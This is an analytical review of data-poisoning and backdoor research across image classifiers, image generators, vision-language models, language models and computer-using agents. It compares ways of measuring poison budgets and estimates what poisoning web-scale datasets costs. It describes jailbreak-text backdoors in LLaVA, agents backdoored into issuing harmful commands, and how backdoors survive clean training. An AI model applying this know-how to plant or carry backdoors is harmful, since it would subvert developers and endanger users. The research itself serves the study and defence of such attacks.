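A near-constant count doesn't contradict the conjecture, because the limit concerns the best possible defence, not ordinary training. If *N/n* is 100,000 and 250 poisons are enough to compromise a model, the conjecture still holds, and the gap shows how much a better learner might gain. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that learners can in principle defend against attacks whose share of the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, which includes attacks that use a constant number of poisons.

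Deep Partition Aggregation, a known defence, shows where the gap comes from. It splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. An added poison lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With about *N/n* parts of *n* samples each, every model has enough data to learn the target, and the attacker has to corrupt a substantial fraction of the parts to change the outcome. The number of poisons this defence tolerates therefore grows in proportion to *N*. Ordinary training produces a single model that learns from every poison, and nothing in the procedure makes the required number of poisons grow with the dataset.

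Wang and colleagues tested the link between *n* and robustness by giving the voting models better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). On CIFAR-10, the models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the defence tolerated about twice as many poisons. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the defence tolerated more than three times as many poisons. This confirms that learning from fewer samples makes the voting defence stronger. The experiment doesn't test whether some other defence could exceed the conjectured limit.

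The conjecture doesn't guarantee that a realistic attack with *N/n* poisons will work, either. It assumes an attacker who can delete samples and knows how the clean data is distributed, unlike most people who post material on the web. It also counts an attack as successful whenever the model loses the correct answer, even if the model doesn't produce the answer the attacker wanted. So even if *N/n* were below 100 in a small dataset, the failure of 100 documents to produce a gibberish backdoor would not be evidence against the conjecture.

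## How the stage and settings of training change the number needed

Any count of the clean data on a concept has to specify when the model saw it, because its effect depends on the timing. Clean samples seen before the first poison set the model's starting point but are no longer part of the training loss. Those mixed in with the poisons counteract them while the model is learning the poisoned behaviour, and those seen later can erase that behaviour.

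Developers often update an existing model instead of training a new one. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each continued from an earlier version. If old data counted as much as new data, such models would be almost impossible to poison, because they have already been trained on so much of it.

### Clean data from before the poison

Shan and colleagues attacked three trained image generators (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) by adding mislabelled images to the 100,000 new image-caption pairs used to update them. Although the models had already seen an average of 986,000 clean samples for each attacked concept, 750 mislabelled images gave a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 gave more than 90%.

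The model trained from scratch had far less clean data on each concept, but judging by its results with 500 and 1,000 mislabelled images, it too would probably have reached 85% at around 750. The table shows what 750 poisons amount to in each case. The figure of 160 assumes that concepts were as common in the update as in the original training data.

| Model and clean data counted | *m* | *p/N* | *p/m* |
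|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, all data | 2,260 | 0.075% | 33% |
| Updated, new data only | about 160 | 0.75% | about 470% |
| Updated, old and new data | 986,000 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |

Both shares vary widely while the count stays the same. (According to an appendix to the paper, the update contained 50,000 pairs, which would double both shares in the second row.) However, the models also differed in design and size, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the poisoned behaviour, so the constant count is weaker evidence for the count view than it seems.

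If the two kinds of model respond to poison in the same way, the 986,000 old samples protected against it about as much as the 2,100 extra related samples in the from-scratch data. By this rough calculation, each old sample counted for only about 1/470 of a sample mixed in with the poisons.

The optimised poisons show the same pattern. About 100 were enough for the finished models, and 200 had a 96% success rate in Stable Diffusion XL, whereas 2% of 986,000 would be nearly 20,000. The 2% figure comes only from the model trained from scratch, so it can't be applied to all the data a model has ever been trained on.

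Shan and colleagues also attacked many concepts at once, with 100 poisons for each, until the whole model deteriorated. They measured the damage by how well a model's pictures matched their prompts. Stable Diffusion XL, which was updated on new data, reached a certain level of damage with 250 poisoned concepts (25,000 poisons), while the model trained from scratch reached the same level with 500 (50,000 poisons). However, the poisons made up 20% of the updated model's new data, compared with about 5% of the other model's training set. Neither the number of poisons nor their share of the whole dataset therefore predicts the damage in both models.

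Earlier training data mattered little in language models too, at least when Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia at different points in its training. It did matter when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 samples. Some of the backdoor survived to the end of fine-tuning when 20 poisons came at the start, but no backdoor formed when the same 20 came at the end, after thousands of harmless samples. When the whole set had only 1,000 samples, fewer than 20 poisons at the end were enough.

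The harmless samples had nothing to do with the trigger or with refusing requests, so the class-share view doesn't explain why they made the attack harder. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the harmless fine-tuning moved the model's weights to a point from which the behaviour was harder to learn. The effect disappeared with more poisoned samples, and 100 placed at the end worked about as well as 100 mixed in at random.

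### Learning rate and crowded batches

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the German experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues scaled the learning rate with a multiplier in OpenAI's service. Lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 in a dataset of 1,000 samples raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number had stayed between 50 and 90 when the dataset grew a hundredfold.

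The simple formula for the count view correctly predicts that a lower learning rate raises the number of poisons needed, but it gets the size of the increase wrong. It assumes that the poisons' total push on the model is proportional to the learning rate times the number of poisons, so cutting the rate sixteenfold should have raised the requirement from 20 to 320. Perhaps a model needs some minimum number of different examples however large its steps are. Lower learning rates also raised the number for Llama. But Pythia needed about the same number of poisoned batches with the original learning rates as with a single low one, though the results were noisier at the highest rate.

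The timing of the poisons also matters when the learning rate falls during training. When Souly and colleagues lowered Llama's learning rate steadily towards zero, randomly mixed poisons worked as well as before, but poisons placed at the end of training failed because the steps had become too small.

Concentrating poisoned sequences in fewer batches raises the number needed. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 text sequences. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing between poisoned batches had little effect. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the behaviour, but slightly fewer steps.

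Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. All the poisons in a batch act on the same version of the model, so many of them probably teach it the same thing. Splitting 500 poisons evenly across five batches gives the model five chances to adjust instead of one.

Crowding is unlikely in a large, shuffled dataset with few poisons, but it complicates comparisons between experiments. Pythia learned to switch to German from four fully poisoned batches, a total of 4,096 sequences. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the same behaviour from 50 to 90 poisons with a batch size of one, so each poison had its own update. Comparing only the poison counts would suggest that Pythia was about fifty times harder to attack, but the experiments also differed in how the poisons were batched, the models and the learning rates.

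### Clean data from after the poison

A success rate measured right after poisoning does little to predict how long the backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues took three Pythia models poisoned at different densities and spacings, all of which switched to German almost every time when triggered, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors weakened at different speeds, and one initially faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

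Another run used five full batches of poisoned data near the end of Pythia's training, then clean text for the rest of the original schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the last. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but clean training soon made this rare, which would make the backdoor harder to notice.

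The content of the later data seems to matter more than the amount. About a million sequences of clean text in that run left the backdoor partly working. When the researchers instead fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on just 2,000 German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost vanished. The two kinds of training used different settings, so the ratio between the two amounts of data means little, but the contrast fits the idea that clean data weakens a backdoor mainly when it contradicts the poison.

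Unrelated data can still erase a backdoor if there is enough of it. When the poisons came first in Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later samples reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisons. A fixed poison count therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, even if no clean sample contains the trigger.

Shan and colleagues found more persistence in an image generator. After they poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 optimised samples and then updated it on 200,000 random clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. At the average frequency of their concepts, the clean pairs would have included only about 330 related samples, fewer than the poisons. The result shows that ordinary updates remove such an attack slowly, but not how well a few thousand correct pictures of the attacked concept would remove it.

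### Percentages in small fine-tuning sets

Vision-language models are usually fine-tuned on a fairly small set of images and texts. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attacked this fine-tuning in LLaVA, an open assistant, to make it obey harmful requests whenever a chosen image accompanied them. They took a set of 9,198 images with descriptions and replaced between one and 92 of the descriptions with a text known to make assistants ignore their safety rules. They tried two such texts and had ChatGPT judge whether the answers were harmful. For the first text, the table also gives the verdicts of Llama Guard, an open model for detecting harmful content.

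| Poisoned images | Share of set | First text | First text, Llama Guard | Second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0% |
| 92 | 1% | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% |

A model fine-tuned without poison gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time, so a single poisoned image made a large difference with the first text and none with the second. The table doesn't establish how success depends on the number of poisoned images, because the attack with the first text was strongest at 92 images by ChatGPT's ratings but weakest by Llama Guard's. The result for one poisoned image also comes from only one choice of image, so it is weak evidence for how many are needed in general.

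Two things probably explain why one image could be enough. No clean sample in the set paired the same image with its proper description, so nothing contradicted the poison. The first text also already worked on LLaVA nearly half the time when a user typed it in, so the model only had to learn to recall that text when given the image.

Percentages are a poor guide to such results. One sample in 9,198 is 0.01% of the set, the smallest share any attack on that set can use. In the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, 0.01% would be 40,000 samples. An attack on the larger set would therefore need 40,000 poisons if the required share stayed the same, but only one if the required count did. Tao and colleagues did not vary the dataset size, so their experiment supports neither prediction. Small percentages are also easy to misprint. The paper's list of dataset sizes gives 92 images as 0.01% of the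 set, but the correct figure is 1%.

The same problem affects comparisons between fine-tuning studies. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned models to mention bananas in their captions whenever an image contained a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. The dataset had about 350,000 samples, so the model was trained on around 700 poisons, more than seven times as many as at the highest dose in *ImgTrojan*, even though the poisoning rate was only a fifth as high. Their standard training also made three passes through the data, which would show the model those poisons about 2,100 times.

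The same poisoning rate can give very different results on the same task. Liang and colleagues found that at a 5% rate, a small patch used as a trigger worked on 99.5% of test photographs when the fine-tuning images were also photographs. When they converted the fine-tuning images to an expressionist style, the patch worked on only 7.7%. They think the model had failed to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. The patch worked well again when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning images were in the original style. A trigger blended into the whole image worked about 99% of the time, whichever style the fine-tuning images were in.

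Later fine-tuning on clean data had mixed effects on the LLaVA attack. Tao and colleagues trained the models with 92 poisoned images on another 10,000 clean samples. Success with the first text fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, but success with the second rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. They suggest that the extra training made the model more conversational and less inclined to refuse. If so, the rise may reflect generally weaker safety training rather than a stronger backdoor.

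### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean training

The hardest case for an attacker is to poison only the first stage of training and have the effect survive all later stages. Hu and colleagues tested this with their computer-using agents by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text. The clean training that followed included five passes through about 144,000 examples of good answers, then about 9,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practice on 200 tasks.

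The backdoor survived this clean training. With the ordinary-looking trigger, its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before these stages, the rate averaged only 30.2% because the model had not yet learned the agent's format. Here clean training exposed the poisoned behaviour instead of removing it. None of this training targeted the backdoor, unlike the German questions in the Pythia experiment.

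These rates depend heavily on the scoring, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces a harmful command. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and that an attacker needs only one success. The table compares this score with the proportion of individual attempts that contained the command.

| Model size | At least one of 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Single attempts |
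|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Success rises about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest by the first score, and more than seventyfold by the second. The two scores also show that the backdoor worked unevenly. If the middle model had a 10.9% chance of giving the command at every attempt, it would do so at least once in 32 attempts on about 97% of prompts. It did so on 52%, so some prompts or runs must have produced the command repeatedly and others hardly ever.

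The main experiment held the poison count and the poisoning rate constant, so it isolates the effect of model size. The lower-dose runs for the largest model reduced the count and the rate together. Only the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents in every model kept the count fixed while the amount of text grew, and model size also grew in those runs.

One comparison between these experiments is hard to explain by either the number or the rate of poisoned documents. With a rare string as the trigger, the middle model's success rate averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, and the best of its three runs reached 9.4%. A model of the same size reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, about a tenth as many and at a quarter of the poisoning rate. Its shorter training run, of only 40 billion tokens, doesn't explain why fewer and more diluted poisons worked better. The 20.8% comes from a single run,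 so chance may account for much of the gap.

Carlini and Terzis likewise found that larger CLIP models were easier to backdoor, but the effect of model size isn't universal. Tao and colleagues also poisoned nine images in the training set of a LLaVA model with 13 billion parameters, almost twice the size of their main one. Compared with the smaller model, success fell from 61.4% to 27.3% with the first text but rose from zero to 22.2% with the second. Even in the agents, the kind of poisoned document mattered more than model size. When Hu and colleagues used a different kind at the same dose, the largest model's success rate was 3.2% instead of 92.7%.

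## How the choice of target and the strength of each sample change the number needed

Measuring the budget by poison count, whole-set share or class share assumes that poisons are interchangeable and targets equally hard. Differences in either can change *L* or *G* in the condition behind the class-share view, *p/m* > *L/G*, where *L* is the loss that the poisoned behaviour adds per related clean sample and *G* is the loss it saves per poison. For example, *L* is small if the model barely recognises the target. If the poisons all train the model to do the same thing, one change to the model fits them all and *G* is large. An attacker could therefore need very different numbers of poisons for two concepts with the same number of related clean samples, *m*.

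### The same budget on different targets

Xu and colleagues tried to make models misclassify 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, and poisoned 1% of the training set (500 images) for each attack. The average success rate was 78.94% over eight trained models per attack, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on every model and 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of them. The poisoning budget, whether measured as a count or a share, was the same for every attack, so it can't explain the difference.

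Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, tested the choice of target image and the pair of classes as separate influences on their attack. A year later, Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised earlier papers for testing only one or two class pairs, and called the effect of the pair dramatic. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on a pair from its original paper and 92% on random pairs. For convex polytope, the figures were 83% and 88%, a five-point gap that could easily be chance with 100 trials per figure.

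The destination class had a clearer effect in the later experiments. When Xu and colleagues attacked ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest destination to 93% for the easiest. For cats, it ranged only from 92% to 99%.

### Predicting which targets are hard

Xu and colleagues propose four quantities that a defender can calculate without running an attack:

- Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the fraction of correct predictions for an image during clean training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 models for 40 passes each and checked the prediction after every pass, which gives 4,000 predictions per image.
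- The dominant prediction score is the fraction of those predictions that went to the most common label, right or wrong. It doesn't require the true label.
- The poisoning distance is the smallest *η* for which a clean model with parameters *θ* predicts the destination class after its parameters change to *θ* − *η* × *g*. Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on the target image when it carries the destination label.
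- The budget lower bound applies the threshold share from Lu and colleagues' theory to the model at the end of that step.

EPA and the dominant prediction score describe the image alone, while the other two also depend on the destination class.

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. Poisoning may not explain all of this gap, because clean models already misclassify many low-EPA images, sometimes as the destination class. For this reason, they excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and destination when analysing the other two measures.

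A second test avoided most of that problem by using a pre-trained network and only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope, another attack on single images, succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively. The finished model's confidence could not replace EPA. In an attack from aeroplanes to birds, the images it classified with 99.99% confidence were easier to poison than those with 99.85%.

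EPA predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which explained about 26%. The dominant prediction score was a weaker predictor for both attacks, and its correlation of −0.095 with the success of gradient matching could be due to chance.

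On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 images each, the prediction failed. With one destination class, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the images predicted to be hard and 25% of those predicted to be easy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy predictions from models trained on too little data per class. If they are right, EPA may also be unreliable for the rare concepts that make up most of a web dataset.

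The poisoning distance and the budget bound are useful for comparing destinations. For each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the destinations where attacks succeeded most and least often. Each measure ranked the pair correctly for eight classes. Both misranked the pair for horses, even though the two success rates differed by 18 percentage points. The bound is not an absolute minimum, because it applies to one poisoned model and an attack might reach a different one with fewer poisons.

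### How many extra poisons a hard target needs

Xu and colleagues also varied the poisoning budget for the dog class, which is generally easy to attack. The counts below are based on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Poisons | Whole-set share | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 375 | 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
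| 500 | 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The hard dog targets needed about three times as many poisons as the easy ones to reach a 95% success rate. The difference almost disappears at 500 poisons, the usual 1% budget, so a study that tested only that budget would not have shown it.

Another test suggests that extra poisons can't always make up for a hard target. On ten high-EPA images, gradient matching succeeded 63.8% of the time with 500 poisons and 72.5% with 2,500, with no steady rise in between. On ten low-EPA images, it succeeded 70% of the time with only 50 poisons, a fiftieth of the larger number. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely a property of the target.

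How hard an image is to poison also depends on the attack. On a different network, VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded on 96.9% of images with middling EPA for one destination class, while bullseye polytope succeeded on 3.1%. Some of the ten resistant images might have been easy to poison with a different method.

Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest images, since an average over random ones makes the attack look stronger than it is. That is sensible for judging how powerful a method is, but an attacker who doesn't care which image the model gets wrong will choose an easy one. A defender planning for that attacker therefore needs the figures for the easiest targets. Xu and colleagues do advise defenders to protect low-EPA images first.

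### Selecting concepts and samples

Attackers have more choices when they poison image-text models, because any concept can be linked to any other. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *MP-Nav*, argue that existing attacks waste much of their budget by choosing both the concepts and the samples at random. The many benign samples can then dilute the poisons so much that the attack fails. Their method instead picks pairs of concepts with similar meanings and samples it rates as robust. They report that this significantly improved two existing attacks while the models remained useful for ordinary tasks.

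Better selection leaves the number of poisoned samples and the size of the dataset unchanged, so dilution here can't mean a lower share in the sense of the earlier sections. The benefit must come from giving each poisoned sample more influence relative to the clean data. Choosing similar concepts probably lowers *L*, since the model has less to unlearn if it already represents them similarly. But the choice of concepts can also change *m*, so a fair test of selection would have to hold *m* constant.

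Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) later tested the MP-Nav attack on a vision-language model in *TraceGuard*, a study of defences. The attack succeeded 94.33% of the time without any defence. They trained one model and did not compare the attack with randomly selected poisons, so the result confirms that the attack works but does not show how much the selection contributes.

### Why consistent samples count for more

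The simple formula for the count view assumed that all poisons push the model in the same direction. When they don't, only part of each push serves the attacker. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between a typical push and the direction the attacker wants, which is 1 for a push straight towards the goal and 0 for one at right angles to it. The useful parts add up, so with *g* as the size of a typical poison's gradient, the total push is proportional to

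*p* × *g* × *c*.

When the poisons are varied, the remaining parts point in different directions and largely cancel. If *c* is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the attacker needs four times as many poisons for the same push.

Li and colleagues show what makes two samples push in the same direction. For a linear layer of a network,

similarity of the two updates = similarity of the layer's inputs × similarity of the errors at its output,

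where each similarity is a cosine. Two poisons with the same destination tend to produce similar errors. If the network also represents them similarly, their updates reinforce each other. If it represents them as unrelated things, the product is close to zero, even though both carry the same false lesson. Ordinary captioned images vary in both respects. This would help to explain why one poison can outweigh many clean samples, and why Shan and colleagues needed roughly ten times as many mislabelled images as optimised ones.

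One of Li and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. To evade their own filter, they changed the images in a strong backdoor attack's poisons and varied the wording across four alternative phrasings. The filter then caught only 1% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87.40% to 8.07%. Because the images and the wording changed together, the test can't show how much of the drop came from the greater variety.

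A poison sample's effect on training depends on the size of its gradient as well as the direction. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues pointed out that poisons with correct labels tend to have small gradients, because the model already fits them well. Their updates may then be too weak to counteract those from clean data, even when they point in the direction the attacker wants.

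The value of *c* also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made for a single network overfit its current parameters and failed to steer newly initialised networks. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, 25 bullseye-polytope poisons in 2,500 images succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network, but 8.5% of the time on two other types of network. No other attack in that test exceeded 33% with the same number of poisons, even on the known network.

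Consistency helps only up to a point. The calculation holds only while the model changes little. As the model learns the false association, its errors on the poisons shrink, and each further near-copy adds less. A very uniform set can also teach too narrow an association. When Chen and colleagues used gradient matching against photographs of a car, poisons made for one viewpoint mostly failed on the others. Similarly, Liang and colleagues' patch trigger rarely worked on photographs after the model was fine-tuned on images in a single style.

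### What two budgets must share to be comparable

Three papers tested gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% success, Schwarzschild and colleagues 45%, and Xu and colleagues 78.94%. The last figure covers only aeroplanes and comes from models trained for 40 passes through the data instead of the benchmark's 200, differences that the 1% budget doesn't show.

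A stated budget therefore needs a description of the attack, including how far the attacker may alter each sample. When Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the permitted change to each pixel, the clean-label backdoor's success fell from 86% to 10% with the same 500 poisons. Researchers should also report what the attacker knows about the model and whether the poisons replace clean samples or add to them. Xu and colleagues replace clean images and note that this makes attacks easier.

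Researchers should describe the target just as exactly, including which concept or image they attacked, which output they wanted instead, and how they chose both. For single images, it matters whether the attack must work on one file or on any picture of the object. Flipping the target image from left to right, for example, cut the feature collision attack's success rate from 92% to 7%.

Readers can convert between the three measures only if a paper gives *p*, *N*, *m* and the rule for deciding which clean samples count towards *m*. A percentage alone is not enough, even for one attack, because success at a fixed 1% changed with the size of the dataset. The stage of training can matter even more. With 1% of the data poisoned, Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time when only the last layer of a pre-trained ResNet-18 was trained, but 3% of the time when the whole network was trained from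 scratch.

Finally, a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of trials and the spread between targets. If each of *n* trials uses a new random target and the success rate is *q*, the standard error is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). At a success rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points for ten trials and 5 for a hundred. Training more models on the same few targets helps much less, because it reduces only the part of the error that comes from random differences between training runs. In Xu and colleagues' attack from aeroplanes to birds, the success rates for high-EPA images had a standard deviation of 37 points, so an average over ten such images would have a standard error of about 12 points.

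The spread also affects how much a larger budget can help. An average success rate of 50% could mean that the attack works half the time on every target, or that it always works on half of them and never on the rest. More poisons would probably raise the rate in the first case but, judging by the ten resistant images, might do little in the second.

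## What each measure implies for the cost of an attack

CLIP's original training set and LAION-400M, a public dataset built to resemble it, each contain 400 million image-caption pairs. At that size, published results imply poisoning budgets from a few hundred samples to several million.

| Assumption | Where it comes from | Poisons in 400 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the whole set | customary budget for image classifiers | 4,000,000 |
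| 0.01% of the whole set | CLIP backdoor, Carlini and Terzis | 40,000 |
| 0.0001% of the whole set | single image in CLIP, Carlini and Terzis | 400 |
| Fixed count | Souly and colleagues; Shan and colleagues | 250 to 1,000 |
| 2% of the class, concept in 0.04% of captions | Shan and colleagues | 3,200 |
| 2% of the class, related data 0.2% of the set | Shan and colleagues | 16,000 |

The estimate of 4 million poisons is the least reliable, because its 1% budget comes from work on datasets such as CIFAR-10, which is 8,000 times smaller. Measuring poisons as a share of the whole dataset doesn't require assuming 1%. The shares that worked on CLIP in 2021 give 40,000 poisons for a backdoor and 400 for targeting a single image, so the choice of attack changes the estimate by a factor of 100 even under the same measure.

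The fixed counts come from experiments that used 250 documents to plant the gibberish backdoor in language models and 1,000 mislabelled images to poison already trained image generators. Neither experiment involved a contrastive model.

The class-share estimate of 3,200 poisons is 2% of 160,000, the number of captions that would contain a word with a frequency of 0.04%. But Shan and colleagues measured the 2% against all related clean data, not just captions with the exact word. For more than 92% of concepts, related data makes up less than 0.2% of the set, or 800,000 images here, and 2% of that is fewer than 16,000 poisons. Individual concepts vary much more, with the same rule giving 960 for "alien" and about 262,000 for "portrait". The 2% is also an average from a model trained on a million pairs, so all these figures assume that it holds in a dataset 400 times as large.

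Optimised poisons also take computing time. Shan and colleagues needed 94 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, 3,200 images take three and a half days and 4 million take twelve years.

### What control of web images cost

The images behind a public dataset's web addresses can change after its release. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated how much of ten such datasets an outsider could have controlled, and at what price. They found that $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The next table shows how much of five of the datasets $1,000 would have bought. The shares are minimums, and the last column is calculated from them.

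| Dataset | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

For three older face datasets, the share was between 0.17% and 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M was already at 0.1% the day it was released, because compiling it had taken almost a year.

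At these prices, an attacker could afford every budget in the first table except the largest. At most 0.71% of LAION-400M, about 2.9 million images, could be taken over this way at any price, so an attacker could not control 1% of the dataset. An attacker who needs captions on a particular subject has fewer images to choose from and pays more for each. Carlini and colleagues found 10,000 suitable images for no more than $1,000, or up to ten cents each, compared with about half a cent each for images on any subject.

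A changed image affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, including at least ten a month for LAION-400M. The maintainers of six datasets have since published a way to check for changed images, so the prices reflect how exposed the datasets were at the time of the study.

### The test on LAION-400M

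Carlini and colleagues tested whether so few images could matter by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. The first of their two goals was to make the model assign a chosen image to an unrelated class. They picked ten classes, such as "apple", and one unrelated image for each. For each class, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions contained the class name with copies of the chosen image. The trained model assigned six of the ten chosen images to their intended classes.

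The second goal was to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP embeddings, flag ten harmless images as sexually explicit. Each image again replaced 1,000 others, this time images whose captions the dataset listed as unsafe. The paper reports a success rate of 90% in one place and above 90% in another, so the attack worked for nine or all ten images. This goal is probably easier because the filter flags an image that is close enough to any concept on a list, while the first goal requires one class to score higher than 999 others.

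Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset (an appendix misprints this as 0.000025%). All twenty attacks shared a single model to save money, so their poisons together made up 0.005% of the dataset. With ten images per goal, the standard error of the 60% result is about 15 percentage points. Variation between training runs cannot be estimated from one model.

The obvious comparison is with the attack on single images in 2021:

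| | Carlini and Terzis | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 400 million |
| Poisons per image | 3 | 1,000 |
| Whole-set share | 0.0001% | 0.00025% |
| Success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Models trained | 32 | 1 |
| Captions | chosen by the attacker | fixed in advance |
| Image network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 3,072 |

The dataset grew by a factor of 133 and the number of poisons by a factor of 333, so the poisons' share of the dataset rose only by a factor of 2.5. This looks like evidence for the whole-set share, which would predict that a 40% success rate in the larger dataset takes about 400 poisons, whereas a strict count view would predict three.

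But Carlini and colleagues chose 1,000 samples in advance and reported no results for three or any other smaller number, so the attack may have needed far fewer. The 2023 attack was also harder because the attacker had to use the captions that came with the available images, whereas the 2021 attacker could write or select any caption. A caption that contains the word "apple" may be about a pie or a phone, and such a sample does little to link the image to the fruit.

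The choice of classes may matter too. Each class name had to occur in at least 1,000 captions of easily obtained images, which favours common words. If clean data on the destination concept makes the attack harder, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest for "person", then common destinations are harder to attack. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that dataset size matters for single images. Training on both datasets with the same captions and with 3, 30 and 300 poisons would be a much better test.

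### From published samples to trained-on samples

All these budgets count samples that a model trains on. An attacker who posts material on the web doesn't know what a developer will collect, and Shan and colleagues expect that a large portion of published poisons will never enter a training set. If a fraction *s* enters the training set, an attacker who needs *n* poisons there must publish *n/s*.

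For text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated *s* by simulating additions to other people's web pages. They found that 3.4% of pages had a place for such text, that 71.9% of additions survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and that 5.5% of those survived filtering. Hence

*s* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

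An attacker would need about 190,000 attempts on random pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Most of these attempts would fail because the page doesn't accept outside text. An attacker who targeted only pages that do would need roughly 6,300 attempts, since about 4% of additions to those pages get through.

The type of poison also matters when developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, as some do. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish backdoors but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The count of 250 comes from a gibberish backdoor, so it may not apply to a developer who rewrites all of its training text.

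Images face a different set of losses. Some addresses stop working: *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that 1.12 billion of the 1.39 billion in DataComp-1B, another public list, were still valid. Filtering then removes far more. Builders of recent image generators keep only a small part of what they collect:

- *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a reduction from about 10 billion pairs to 1.3 billion.
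- *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes one from about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion.
- Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, kept 46.3 million of the 2.1 billion images in LAION-2B-en, or 2.2%.

If poisons survived filtering as often as other images, an attacker who wanted 3,200 of them in the final set would have to publish about 25,000 at *Mage-Flow*'s survival rate and 145,000 at *MONET*'s. Poisons may survive more often than other images, because most of the reduction in *MONET* came from minimum requirements for resolution and visual appeal, which a professional artist's work would usually meet whether or not the artist had altered it.

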